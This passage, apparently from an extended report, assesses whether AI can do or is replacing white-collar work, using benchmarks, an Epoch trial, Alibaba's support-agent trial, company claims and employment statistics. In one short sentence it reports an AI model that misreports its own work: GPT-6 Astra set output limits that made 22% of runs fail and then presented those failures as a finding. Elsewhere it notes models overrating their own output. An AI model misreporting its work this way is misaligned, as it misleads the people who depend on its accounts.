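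Hong and colleagues warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the requirements the models met may have been the easy ones. The models were good at suggesting research directions but poor at turning them into an experiment that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1, asked for a chart in Epoch's house style and given many examples to follow, crammed in so much information that nothing in it came across clearly.

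The lack of any passes is partly due to how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. With that task included, the result would presumably have been one pass out of 12. If a test drops each task once AI can do it, its results will keep showing failure however much of the job AI takes over.

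Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Yet the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, so an employer who relied on the index would have missed this difference. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the index, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief*.

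Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level in analysing a data centre. Firms routinely buy work of that standard, so output that fails the employee standard can still be useful. On the research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. The Center for AI Safety had found a similar problem in the RLI, where agents overrated their own deliverables until it added the separate critic. This overconfidence is probably worse for an employer than the individual errors, because a junior employee who knows the work is weak can ask for help.

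The trial is small, and Epoch is an unusual employer because its staff study AI. The people setting the standard were also judging candidates for their own jobs, which might have made them strict. But they knew exactly what the work was for, which outside graders usually do not.

### Why the tests disagree

| Test | Work | Who judges | What the score counts | Best score in the sources above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
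| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | People, against the freelancer's version | Projects that a client would accept | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| GDPval | Documents, spreadsheets and research in 44 occupations | Experts, blind | Wins and ties against a professional | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law | An AI system, against a list of facts | Correct answers | 30% (February 2026) |
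| Epoch's trial | Epoch's own research and design work | Epoch, against its employee standard | Average share of requirements met | 82%, with no task passed (November 2026) |

The time that projects take people doesn't seem to explain the RLI's low scores, though Brand and Burnham gave it as part of the reason in February. In the July results, models passed about as many of the long projects as of the short ones. Transcribing music takes a professional little time but remains out of reach for AI, while models finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. APEX-Agents, whose tasks are the shortest, also had much lower scores than GDPval. These results cast some doubt on forecasts that extrapolate from the length of task AI can complete.

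The type of output probably matters more. Models have learned mainly from text and are weaker at judging whether a ring looks well made or an animation is in sync with a voice. GDPval tasks mostly call for documents and spreadsheets, which most white-collar workers also produce, so on this point GDPval is the better guide to their jobs.

GDPval tasks include all the information the worker needs and specify what to produce. RLI briefs are similarly complete, but they ask for a whole finished product, and a client may reject it because of one badly made part. In APEX-Agents, the agent must work out which files matter. In Epoch's trial, it must also learn how the organisation likes things done and judge which results are worth reporting, and Epoch found the models weakest at this.

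The tests also differ in what counts as a pass. An expert comparing two price quotes may prefer the AI's even though both contain an error that the customer would notice. The expert may also prefer the professional's quote when the AI's would have been good enough. Blind preference therefore measures relative quality, and a score of 74% does not mean that an employer could send out 74% of the work unchecked. The RLI's evaluators judge directly whether work is acceptable, but they know which version is the freelancer's, and some may be harder on the AI's.

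Averages cause the most confusion because they can hide how many tasks an agent completes. If one agent meets 65% of the requirements on each of Epoch's 11 tasks, and another completes seven tasks perfectly but meets none of the requirements on the other four, both average about 65%. Yet the first agent cannot take over any task, while the second can take over seven. Epoch's leading models, like the first agent, completed no task. The 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 also includes credit for partly finished work, so it doesn't mean that the agent completed 72.6% of the tasks.

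Tests differ on which model is best. In November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, the same month it trailed Fable 5.2 by 17 points at Epoch. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, finance, law and biology. They chose fields where they expect the strongest models to be worth their price, and deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate. That makes sense for comparing expensive models, but the results are weak evidence about the average office.

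### How far the tests support premise 1

For well-specified assignments in research, writing and analysis, the tests support the premise that AI can already do white-collar tasks. In February 2026, GDPval's experts preferred a model's work to a professional's more often than not, and models have improved since. Models may have trained on the public tasks, which would have inflated that rate, but the finding still holds. Amodei's late-2025 remark about junior office work was therefore reasonable, although the 30% score on APEX-Agents a few months later suggests that models were still far from handling most of that work when they had to navigate the files themselves.

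The support is much weaker for complete jobs. At Epoch, the best models of November 2026 could not take over one of the 11 tasks without someone correcting the result, and in July Fable 5 failed about five out of six RLI projects. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, gives a similar picture from personal use in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He judges Fable 5.2 to be almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but well behind them in some areas. He adds that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

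Brand and Burnham expect that even an AI with near-perfect scores on the RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents would change how professionals work without replacing them. People would delegate more, as programmers already do, and spend more time planning and checking the results. All three benchmarks give the AI a single prompt and grade a single delivery, so none tests whether it can ask a client to clarify what they want or revise its work after a complaint.

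For the accounts payable clerk, entering invoices and drafting a reply to a supplier resemble the specified tasks that models already do well. Working out what to do about a bill that looks wrong is more like the open-ended part of Epoch's trial, where models did badly. None of these tests covers chasing a manager for a missing approval, so they provide no evidence on whether AI can do it.

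## Has AI replaced customer support workers?

Customer service representatives have the second-highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 70%. Most of the job is conversation, and firms keep written rules for answering common questions. If current AI systems can replace a whole class of office workers, that should show up first in customer support. The evidence is also better than for most office jobs, because companies log every contact and can see whether the customer comes back.

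### How a support system handles a contact

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop asking where a refund is. The AI system has to identify the request, which is harder if the message begins "this is the third time I'm asking". It retrieves the shop's refund policy and the customer's order record. If the record shows the payment went out on Tuesday, the system tells the customer. If the payment failed, the system may be able to resend it. If it can do neither, it hands the conversation to a person.

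Older chatbots mostly matched keywords and linked to help pages. Language models are much better at working out what a customer wants and explaining a policy. Issuing a refund also requires access to the payment software and permission to use it, so a support system's usefulness depends on the firm's computer systems and rules as well as on the model.

*Learning When to Automate* (2026) describes this as a two-stage arrangement, in which the chatbot takes each request first and a person handles those it cannot settle. People get the harder cases, so the share of contacts that AI handles overstates the work it removes. If AI takes half of a shop's contacts, but those contacts used to fill only 30% of staff time, the shop has saved at most 30% of staff hours.

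### Resolution and containment

Companies usually report either the containment rate of these systems, which is the share of contacts that end without a human agent joining, or the resolution rate, which is the share in which the system solves the customer's problem. A customer who gives up, closes the chat and phones instead, or leaves satisfied with a wrong answer counts as contained but not as resolved.

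A headline figure for the share of contacts a firm's AI handles is of little use without a definition. Suppose a firm receives 1,000 contacts in a month and its AI takes 600 of them. The AI passes 180 to staff and contains the other 420, but 100 of those 420 customers still have their problem. The firm could report a containment rate of 70% (420 of the 600 the AI took) or 42% (420 of all 1,000), and a resolution rate of 53% (320 of 600) or 32% (320 of 1,000).

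Companies have difficulty telling whether a support conversation solved the customer's problem, and many assume it did if the customer stops replying. Fin, which makes AI support agents and was formerly called Intercom, counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. When the customer-management software company Salesforce (2026) agreed to buy Fin, it called Fin's resolution rates "industry-leading." That ranking means little unless competitors count unconfirmed resolutions the same way.

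Repeat contact is a better check, though human support doesn't do well on it either. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied a 2024 trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where people handled more than 98% of the chats from start to finish. In 43% of the chats, the customer made contact again about the same issue within seven days. An AI system should therefore be compared with staff handling similar problems.

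### An early assistant for support workers

The main field study of AI in customer support, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), tested a tool that helps workers rather than replacing them. The tool followed each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could send, edit or ignore. The study used data on 5,172 support workers at a large American business software company and its subcontractors. The company introduced the tool mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The tool ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model several generations older than today's.

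The company gave workers the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in workers' output after they got access with the change over the same period among those still waiting. With the tool, workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, mostly because they finished each chat sooner and handled more chats at once. The share of chats resolved rose only slightly.

Less experienced and less skilled workers gained far more, about 30%. Workers with two months' experience and the tool performed as well as workers with more than six months' experience without it. The most skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little. The researchers think the tool passed on the best workers' habits to everyone else. During outages, workers were still more productive than they had been before they got the tool, so they had evidently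 learned from it.

A 15% gain in issues resolved per hour would let the firm handle the same number of customer issues with 13% fewer hours. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on hiring or total demand for labour at the firm, and say their study was not designed to measure employment effects. The larger gain for novices might lead a firm to hire more beginners because they become useful sooner, or to need fewer people of any kind. Fewer workers quit after the tool arrived, mainly because newer ones stayed. That is good for people who already have jobs but leaves fewer vacancies for others.

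The study remains strong evidence of augmentation but provides very little evidence about automation, since a person answered every customer and the model is now about six years old.

### AI that answers customers itself

In a more recent trial at Alibaba, analysed by Wang and colleagues, AI did deal with customers directly. Alibaba ran the trial on Taobao, its main online marketplace, which had about 38,000 support workers. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent that chatted with customers and carried out service tasks. Another 345 workers handled all their chats themselves. The supervisors could take over at any time, and a monitoring program alerted them when a chat seemed to be going wrong.

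Alibaba gave the agent only standardised problems, which made up 5.8% of the chats in the study. The agent took on 11,069 chats, and the table compares them with similar ones that people handled from start to finish. Customers gave ratings out of five.

| What happened | Share of AI's chats | Chat length | Customer rating | Repeat contact within 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | 65% shorter | 0.86 lower | No clear difference |
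| Monitor flagged a problem beyond the AI | 44.1% | 19% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower | 3 points lower (weak evidence) |
| Monitor flagged an unhappy customer | 8.6% | 41% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 points higher |

In the trial, Alibaba selected 5.8% of chats as suitable for the agent, which finished 35% of those without human help, or about 2% of all chats. Both the 35% and 2% figures are accurate, but they give very different impressions of how much support work AI was doing.

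The chats that the agent finished alone did well on the most important measure, since customers came back about as often as they did after talking to a person. Wang and colleagues suggest that these chats got lower ratings because of the agent's style of communication, since it seems to have solved as many problems. But this comparison probably makes the AI look better than it is. The researchers matched chats on the customer, the worker and the type of issue, but couldn't match them on how difficult each conversation would turn out to be. The chats that the AI finished alone are by definition ones that went smoothly, while the matched human chats include some that didn't.

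When the AI had reached its limits, handing over to a person solved the problem, though the chat took longer. Handovers worked badly once the customer was annoyed. Workers who inherited these chats replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and made less effort to find a solution. Wang and colleagues think these workers saw little chance of resolving the problem. Workers who stepped in earlier, on their own initiative, did better. A firm that keeps a small team to take over failed AI chats may therefore find that the team can't fix many of them.

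Supervisors' ratings on the chats that the AI was not allowed to handle rose slightly, by 0.09 points, apparently because the supervisors switched between conversations less. Across all chats, average length fell by 3.2%, with no clear change in ratings or repeat contacts. Alibaba did not save on wages during the trial for the chats the AI handled, because it still paid workers for them, but it extended the system to all its support workers the day after the trial ended.

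Current models are much better than those of August 2024, and Alibaba may have been cautious in choosing which problems to hand over, so the 2% is better read as a minimum than as an estimate for late 2026. The trouble with angry customers may improve more slowly, because it depends partly on how people behave.

### Klarna

Companies' own announcements are more recent and more dramatic than the trials. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time support workers. Some later accounts reported this as layoffs, including *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna laid off 700 workers"; Chum, 2026). Klarna did lay off about 700 people in 2022, before it had the assistant.

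In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company's headcount had fallen by about 40%. *瑞典金融科技公司Klarna* (2026), from the Chinese news site Sina, reports that he attributed this partly to AI and partly to people leaving during a hiring freeze. The two causes are hard to separate, since AI may have allowed Klarna to stop hiring. The 40% is also a poor measure of support jobs, because outside contractors employ most of the people who answer Klarna's customers. Any jobs those workers lost to Klarna's AI assistant would reduce the contractors' headcount, not Klarna's.

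Siemiatkowski also told Bloomberg that month that Klarna had put too much emphasis on cost and that the quality of its service had suffered. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. But Klarna kept the assistant, and in November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time workers, more than before. According to Chum's August 2026 account, the company found it needed experts for complicated cases. Klarna seems to have settled on using AI for routine questions and people for the rest.

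### Salesforce

Salesforce has the strongest claim to have replaced support workers with AI. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in September 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because it needed "less heads". Salesforce said that AI had reduced the number of support cases, so the company no longer refilled vacant support jobs, and that it had moved hundreds of people to other departments.

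Unfilled posts and transfers still count as displacement if AI took over the work. Transfers account for hundreds of the 4,000, so most of the reduction came from people leaving or losing their jobs. Salesforce sells AI support agents to other companies, so its own support department in effect advertises the product. Benioff's figures are therefore weaker evidence than a measured trial, though the cut is too large to dismiss as marketing.

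Salesforce has not reversed course, although a company official said in May 2026 that it aimed to augment people, not replace them, according to Rediff's *Salesforce To Create 'Digital Labour Platforms', Not Replace Humans* (2026). A month later it agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, whose main product answers customers without a person. In August it cut another 133 jobs in Washington state and San Francisco, its third round of layoffs that year. *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round* (Stan, 2026) notes that the official filings don't mention AI, although Benioff credits it.

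### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, made a smaller claim and had to withdraw it. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 call-centre jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones to cope. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank admitted that it had misjudged how many people it needed and offered the workers their jobs back.

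The case shows that a bank can misjudge the effect of its own AI, even with full access to its call records. A bot may well handle 2,000 calls a week without a human while total calls grow by more than that. But 45 jobs are very few at a bank of this size, so the reversal is weak evidence about whether AI can replace support workers in general.

The bank has since continued to automate. In July 2026, iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* reported that the bank was extending an agent that connects customers to the appropriate support. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports that its latest cuts were among technology staff, not in call centres. Neely (2026) describes in *Commonwealth Bank has mapped every task* how the bank has also split every role into tasks. The bank plans to spend roughly $90 million over three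 years on its workforce plans, and more than 34,000 employees already use a career platform that is part of the effort. Neely, a consultant, thinks this is the right way to plan.

Other employers have also changed their minds. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) describes firms that found they still needed human judgement in many roles. Such stories are a poor guide to how common rehiring is, because a firm that quietly leaves vacancies unfilled attracts less attention than one that publicly admits a mistake.

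### How many customer service jobs are left?

The United States had 2,595,750 customer service representatives in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). That figure comes from a survey of employers that covers all wage and salary jobs. The table also gives figures from a separate survey of households, which count only full-time workers. These come from *Employed full time* in FRED, a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

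| Year | Employer survey (May) | Household survey, full-time only |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,879,840 | 2,097,000 |
| 2023 | 2,858,710 | 2,157,000 |
| 2024 | 2,725,930 | 1,936,000 |
| 2025 | 2,595,750 | 1,928,000 |

The occupation was growing before 2022. The employer survey counted 2,067,700 representatives in May 2005, under a slightly different definition, and 2,833,250 in May 2020. Between 2022 and 2025 the count fell by about 284,000, or 10%. Nearly all of the decline came after May 2023. The Daily Herald reported a loss of 130,180 jobs, or 4.8%, in the latest year.

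The timing roughly fits the spread of language models, but the household survey shows a sharp fall in 2024 and almost no change in 2025, when AI agents were becoming better and more common. It also shows more full-time representatives in 2025 than the 1,863,000 counted in 2021. Each employer survey estimate combines three years of responses. The 2025 estimate includes data from as far back as November 2022, so it would probably understate a sudden fall in early 2025.

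Some of the jobs may have gone abroad. Business support services, the industry that includes call-centre contractors, employed about 291,000 representatives in May 2022. The bureau's profile of the occupation, *Customer Service Representatives*, puts the industry's share at 8% of 2,666,000 jobs in 2025, or roughly 213,000. The figures come from different programmes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the industry lost about a quarter of these jobs while the occupation as a whole lost a tenth. Either replacing contractors with AI or switching to cheaper contractors overseas would produce this pattern.

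Many American companies send their support calls to the Philippines, where the outsourcing trade association put industry employment at about 1.7 million in 2023 and 1.8 million in 2024. Employment there grew while the American count fell, which is easier to explain by jobs moving abroad than by AI replacing them everywhere. But the figures also cover back-office work such as accounting, and they end before the best current AI agents existed.

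The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects automation to reduce customer support jobs slowly. It projects 141,800 fewer jobs in 2035 than in 2025, a fall of 5%, as websites, apps and other automated systems take over simple requests, especially in retail. It expects some companies to keep their own staff for matters such as refunds and insurance cover. The employer survey recorded nearly as large a loss in the year to May 2025 alone, so either that year was unusual or the projected decline is too small.

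The occupation can shrink quickly without layoffs. The bureau expects about 289,500 openings a year, all of them to replace people who change occupation or leave work. Leaving fewer than half of those openings unfilled would account for the loss of 130,180 jobs in a year. Layoff announcements are therefore a poor measure of displacement in customer support, and someone looking for a first job would probably notice it before existing staff did.

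These counts would miss some of the best-known cases. The official definition excludes people whose main duty is technical support, which probably rules out most of the workers in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study and many of those who left Salesforce's support department.

### How far the premises hold for customer support

Premise 1, that AI can do the tasks, holds for routine enquiries. Taobao's agent already closed some of these without human help in 2024, and newer models should be able to close more. The premise is less secure for disputes and upset customers, which make up a growing share of the work left for people.

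Premise 2 requires AI to do the work reliably inside firms, and the evidence for it is mixed. When Taobao's agent finished alone, customers didn't come back more often, but they liked the service less. Klarna's chief executive also complained about quality. A firm that cares mainly about cost may accept this, but one that competes on service could have a reason to keep human staff, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects some companies to do.

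Adoption, premise 3, is well under way. Klarna, Alibaba and Salesforce all use AI to talk directly to customers, and none has stopped. But large technology companies are probably ahead of the typical employer, and a local insurance office may have changed very little.

Premise 4, that firms use AI to replace labour, seems true at Salesforce and at least partly true at Klarna. For the occupation as a whole, the data can't separate the effects of AI from those of offshoring or older kinds of self-service. Even if AI caused the entire fall since 2022, which is unlikely, it would have removed about a tenth of the jobs in three years. At the latest year's 4.8% rate of decline, the occupation would take about 14 years to halve. Amodei's forecast is for five years at most, and it covers many occupations that are harder to automate. Mass job loss in customer support by 2030 would need a much faster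 decline than the one recorded up to May 2025. The official count does not yet cover the AI systems that might cause it.

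## Are data entry, telemarketing and routine writing being automated?

When AI handles the easy customer support cases, people still get the difficult ones. Data entry, phone sales and routine writing have fewer difficult cases, so AI might be able to take over nearly the whole job. But data entry and telemarketing had been shrinking for two decades when ChatGPT came out, so it is hard to tell how much AI has added to the decline.

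### Data entry

Data entry keyers copy information from documents such as invoices, application forms and insurance claims into a database. Software has done part of this for decades. Optical character recognition turns a picture of a page into text, and a template specifies where each item is on the page, such as an invoice number in the top right corner. If a supplier moves the number, the template fails, and someone has to build a new one or key the invoice by hand.

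A language model that can read images can extract data from a document without a template. The firm gives it the page and a list of fields, such as supplier, date and total, and the model finds each value wherever it appears. Ordinary software then checks the values, for example by testing whether the line items add up to the total and whether the supplier is in the firm's records. Data from documents that pass goes straight into the database. If a check fails, or the model gives a field a low confidence score, the document goes into a queue for a person, who compares the proposed values with the original and corrects any errors.

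A data entry system's accuracy is higher when measured per field than per document. If each document has ten fields, the system reads each field correctly 99% of the time, and errors in different fields are independent, the chance that a document has no errors is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%. About 956 of every 10,000 documents would then have at least one error. At 99.9% accuracy per field, about 100 would have an error.

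Mistakes tend to cluster, since a blurred scan can spoil several fields at once. A data entry system with 99% accuracy makes 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 fields, but if each affected document has four, only 250 documents contain mistakes.

The labour saved depends mostly on whether the system can flag the documents it got wrong. The table uses assumed times of three minutes to key a document by hand, one minute to check a document, and two minutes to deal with a flagged one. In the third row, the system flags 1,500 documents, including 90% of the 956 faulty ones.

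| Arrangement for 10,000 documents | Staff hours | Faulty documents that get through |
|---|---|---|
| People key everything | 500 | Depends on the staff |
| People check every document | 167 | Few, if they stay alert |
| People check only flagged documents | 50 | About 96 |
| Nobody checks | 0 | About 956 |

With the same model and the same accuracy, the firm saves two-thirds of the work if it has to check everything and nine-tenths if it can rely on the flags. A language model can make flagging harder, because it may fill a smudged field with a plausible date that passes every check. But people make keying mistakes too, which is why some firms have two people key the same document and compare the results, so it is fairer to judge the model against a keyer's error rate than against perfection.

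Data entry keyers have an observed exposure of 67%. According to Anthropic's researchers, their main task, reading documents and entering the data, "sees significant automation" in Claude's traffic. This is good evidence that AI can do the task (premise 1) and that some firms use it (premise 3), but weak evidence for premises 2 and 4, because usage data don't include the error rate or the number of keyers those firms still employ.

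### Telemarketing

An AI voice agent turns the other person's speech into text, uses a language model to produce a reply, and speaks the reply in a synthetic voice. Some newer systems process the audio directly. The agent has to answer within about a second and handle interruptions. It can also use software to book an appointment or transfer the call.

*How Agentic AI Expands Access, Coverage, and Conversion*, from Centerfield, an American marketing company that makes and takes sales calls for big firms, describes a test on about 188,000 potential customers in early 2026. AI-led calls connected 29–36% of the time, compared with 12–18% for the company's older dialing methods. Centerfield attributes the gain to getting past the call-screening software on people's phones, not to better persuasion. It gives no sales figures for these calls. Reaching more people could even create work for human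 sales staff.

Centerfield also compared AI with people on 72,767 calls from customers about car insurance. It reports that AI and people transferred similar shares of callers and led to similar sales, and that AI calls cost about 83% less but ran 48 seconds longer. It did not publish the transfer or sales rates. The AI only had to collect details and pass the caller on, not close the sale. AI now handles 67% of Centerfield's home-services calls and 14% of its insurance calls.

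Other tests of AI on the phone have had mixed results:

- For *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025), seven evaluators scored recorded sales calls without knowing which callers were human. The AI matched people at introductions and product information but was worse at handling objections and closing. The developers then adjusted the system and closed much of the gap. These are scores for technique, not sales.
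- *Monologue vs. Dialogue*, a randomised experiment on 90,000 people, found that a traditional one-way sales message drew an 18.43% higher response rate than an AI that could hold a conversation.
- Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied calls to borrowers who had missed a loan payment and found AI substantially less effective than human callers. Handing the case to a person after six days closed much of the gap. A year later, borrowers whom AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment, and they were more likely to miss later ones.
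- Two field experiments in *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* had the opposite result. AI debt collectors that did not disclose what they were outperformed people by 49–94%, provided the emotion they displayed suited the situation.

Like selling, debt collection depends on getting a reluctant person to pay. Choi and colleagues suggest that people may feel less bound by a promise to an AI, which would explain why AI callers did better when borrowers did not know they were talking to an AI. Better speech would not fix this problem if callers have to identify themselves as AI.

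Voice agents seem to do better when the purpose of the call is to collect information. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then made the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, and those hired were no less productive. The AI's interviews were more consistent and yielded more information relevant to hiring. This fits Centerfield's results for insurance calls, which also follow a fixed set of questions.

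#### Legal limits on artificial voices

American law restricts the calls that AI could most easily take over. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally bars calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the person called has agreed to them. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the Act, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Its rules require written consent for sales calls of this kind. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly.

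Companies may have human telemarketers call strangers whose numbers are not on the national Do Not Call list, but they generally may not use an AI voice for those calls. Legal AI telemarketing therefore mostly consists of calling people who have signed up for such calls and answering people who call in.

In August 2024 the FCC also proposed requiring callers to disclose their use of AI. Two court decisions in 2025 favoured the industry. In January an appeals court struck down a rule that would have required consumers to consent to one seller at a time, which would have hurt companies that collect sales leads for many firms. In June the Supreme Court decided that trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the Act, so a judge could in principle disagree with the FCC that an AI voice is artificial. The law therefore slows adoption (premise 3) without blocking it, and a legal change could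 quickly speed it up.

### Routine writing and translation

Online freelance markets are a good place to look for early displacement because clients hire for one small job at a time and can stop as soon as they start using ChatGPT, without laying anyone off. The platforms also keep records of the jobs. These records are better evidence on writing than the Remote Labor Index, whose freelance projects are mostly visual or audio.

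Most of the studies use a difference-in-differences design. The researchers measure how work changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 for freelancers whose work the chatbot could do, then subtract the change for freelancers whose work it could not do. This removes influences that affected both groups equally, such as a weak economy.

*AI and Jobs* (2023) compared translators with freelancers in construction design. After ChatGPT's release, translators' earnings from translation jobs fell by an average of 29.7% relative to the designers'. Translation's share of the work they accepted also fell, by 5.7 percentage points. Some had presumably moved to other kinds of work, so their total income may have fallen by less.

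Estimates for writing differ much more. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of Upwork work histories. Freelancers in writing-related services got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less. In another study it covers, postings for writing jobs fell 30% relative to postings for manual-intensive work, while software and web development fell 21% and engineering 10%.

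Both estimates could be right, because one counts jobs per freelancer and the other counts openings. If postings fall and some freelancers give up, the remaining work is split among fewer people, so each loses less. The review also reports that writing and translation jobs and active freelancers both declined in number after ChatGPT's release, with jobs falling faster. The 30% drop in postings is therefore closer to a measure of displacement, which includes lost openings, although some of those postings might never have led to a hire.

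*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) also found a substantial fall in demand in the parts of the freelance market that ChatGPT affected. These studies found effects in the same direction, and because they use control groups, they are better evidence of cause than a count of jobs in an occupation.

The main weakness of these studies is that they mostly measure the effect of 2023 chatbots, which were much worse than today's. The effect is probably larger now, unless the clients most willing to switch had already done so. The 2025 review also found some adaptation, with clients asking for more complex and higher-value work. That might support good writers' incomes, but it would not help someone who relied on simple jobs to get started.

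### Employment before and after ChatGPT

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey shows how long the two clerical occupations have been shrinking. The 2002 figures come from the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, and the last two columns are average rates of change.

| Occupation | 2002 | May 2022 | May 2023 | May 2025 | Yearly change, 2002–22 | Yearly change, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
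| Data entry keyers | 376,970 | 157,380 | 154,230 | 127,080 | −4% | −7% |
| Telemarketers | 419,740 | 96,520 | 81,580 | 58,430 | −7% | −15% |

Changes that did not require language models have affected both data entry and telemarketing. Online forms let customers enter their own details, and electronic invoices replaced some paper ones. The Do Not Call list, which opened in 2003, hurt telemarketing, as did people no longer answering unknown numbers. Firms also moved both kinds of work abroad.

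Data entry and telemarketing jobs have both declined faster since 2022. If each occupation had kept shrinking at its 2002–22 rate, there would have been about 138,000 keyers and 77,000 telemarketers in May 2025, roughly 11,000 and 19,000 more than the survey counted. The difference doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause.

The number of telemarketers began falling faster too early for ChatGPT to have been the cause. It fell by 15% in the year to May 2023 and by 15% a year over the next two years. The May 2023 estimate pools six rounds of responses going back to November 2020, and only the last round came after ChatGPT's release. The FCC's ruling makes AI voices an unlikely main cause of the later decline.

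The timing fits an AI effect better for data entry. The employer survey's count of keyers fell by only 2% in the year to May 2023 and then by 9% a year. But in the household survey data on FRED, the number of full-time keyers fell from 514,000 in 2000 to 192,000 in 2022 and 180,000 in 2025, so the decline slowed from about 4% a year to 2%. The household figure is also higher than the employer survey's count of all keyers, so workers and employers evidently describe these jobs differently. The evidence that AI has sped up the loss of data entry jobs is therefore suggestive at best.

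The bureau's *Fastest declining occupations* projects that the number of data entry keyers will fall by 25.5% between 2025 and 2035 and the number of telemarketers by 21.4%. Both declines are slower per year than those of the past two decades. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the bureau explains that it assumes technology will progress at its historical pace and adjusts for AI only where the evidence is convincing. It warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than before, so a forecaster who expects such an advance can reasonably set these projections aside.

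The employer survey shows almost no change in the number of interpreters and translators, from 52,160 in May 2022 to 52,060 in May 2025. But it leaves out the self-employed, whom the freelance studies cover, and it combines translators with interpreters, who work with speech or sign language, often in hospitals and courts. Slator, a news site for the language industry, cites a broader official count of about 78,300 jobs in 2023, about 25,000 (32%) of them held by self-employed people.

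### The strongest case of displacement

The strongest evidence that AI is already automating this work comes from freelance translation and routine writing, which shrank soon after ChatGPT arrived, and by more than similar markets that the chatbot affected less. The evidence for data entry is the next strongest. AI can do most of the keying, and firms are using it for that, but the two employment surveys give conflicting results on whether the jobs are now disappearing faster. Telemarketing has lost the largest share of its jobs, but its losses have the weakest link to AI.

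These occupations are small compared with white-collar work as a whole. Management, business and finance, legal and office support occupations had 40.7 million employees in May 2025. That is a narrow count of white-collar work, since it leaves out computing, engineering, teaching and sales. The 25,000 self-employed translators and interpreters are equal to about 0.06% of that count, and if they all lost 30% of their work, the loss would be about 7,500 full workloads. All translators and interpreters, data entry keyers and telemarketers together number about 264,000, equal to 0.65% of the count. Adding writers, including freelancers, would probably bring the total to around 1%.

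Many more people do some data entry as part of a broader job. In May 2025 the United States had 1.37 million bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks, including accounts payable clerks, and 2.46 million general office clerks. Together they make up about 9% of the 40.7 million. Software that reads invoices reliably could take over the data entry in all these jobs, but whether the jobs disappear depends on how much other work the clerks have and what their employers do with the time saved.

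## How much time and output do workers gain from AI?

Published estimates of what workers gain from AI range from a 19% loss of time to nearly three times the output. Much of the spread comes from what researchers measure. Some studies time people on a single task, some count what a team produces, and others look at a firm's sales per employee or a country's output per hour. The gain usually shrinks at each step from a single task to a whole economy. The source of the estimate also matters, because workers can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them.

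### Single tasks

Early chatbot experiments found large gains. In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang had professionals do short writing assignments, and those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time and got better marks for quality. Another team found that Boston Consulting Group consultants using GPT-4 worked about 25% faster and did better work on tasks that suited the model. On a problem the researchers designed to be beyond the model, consultants with AI were more likely to get the answer wrong. The team called this uneven boundary of AI's abilities the "jagged frontier".

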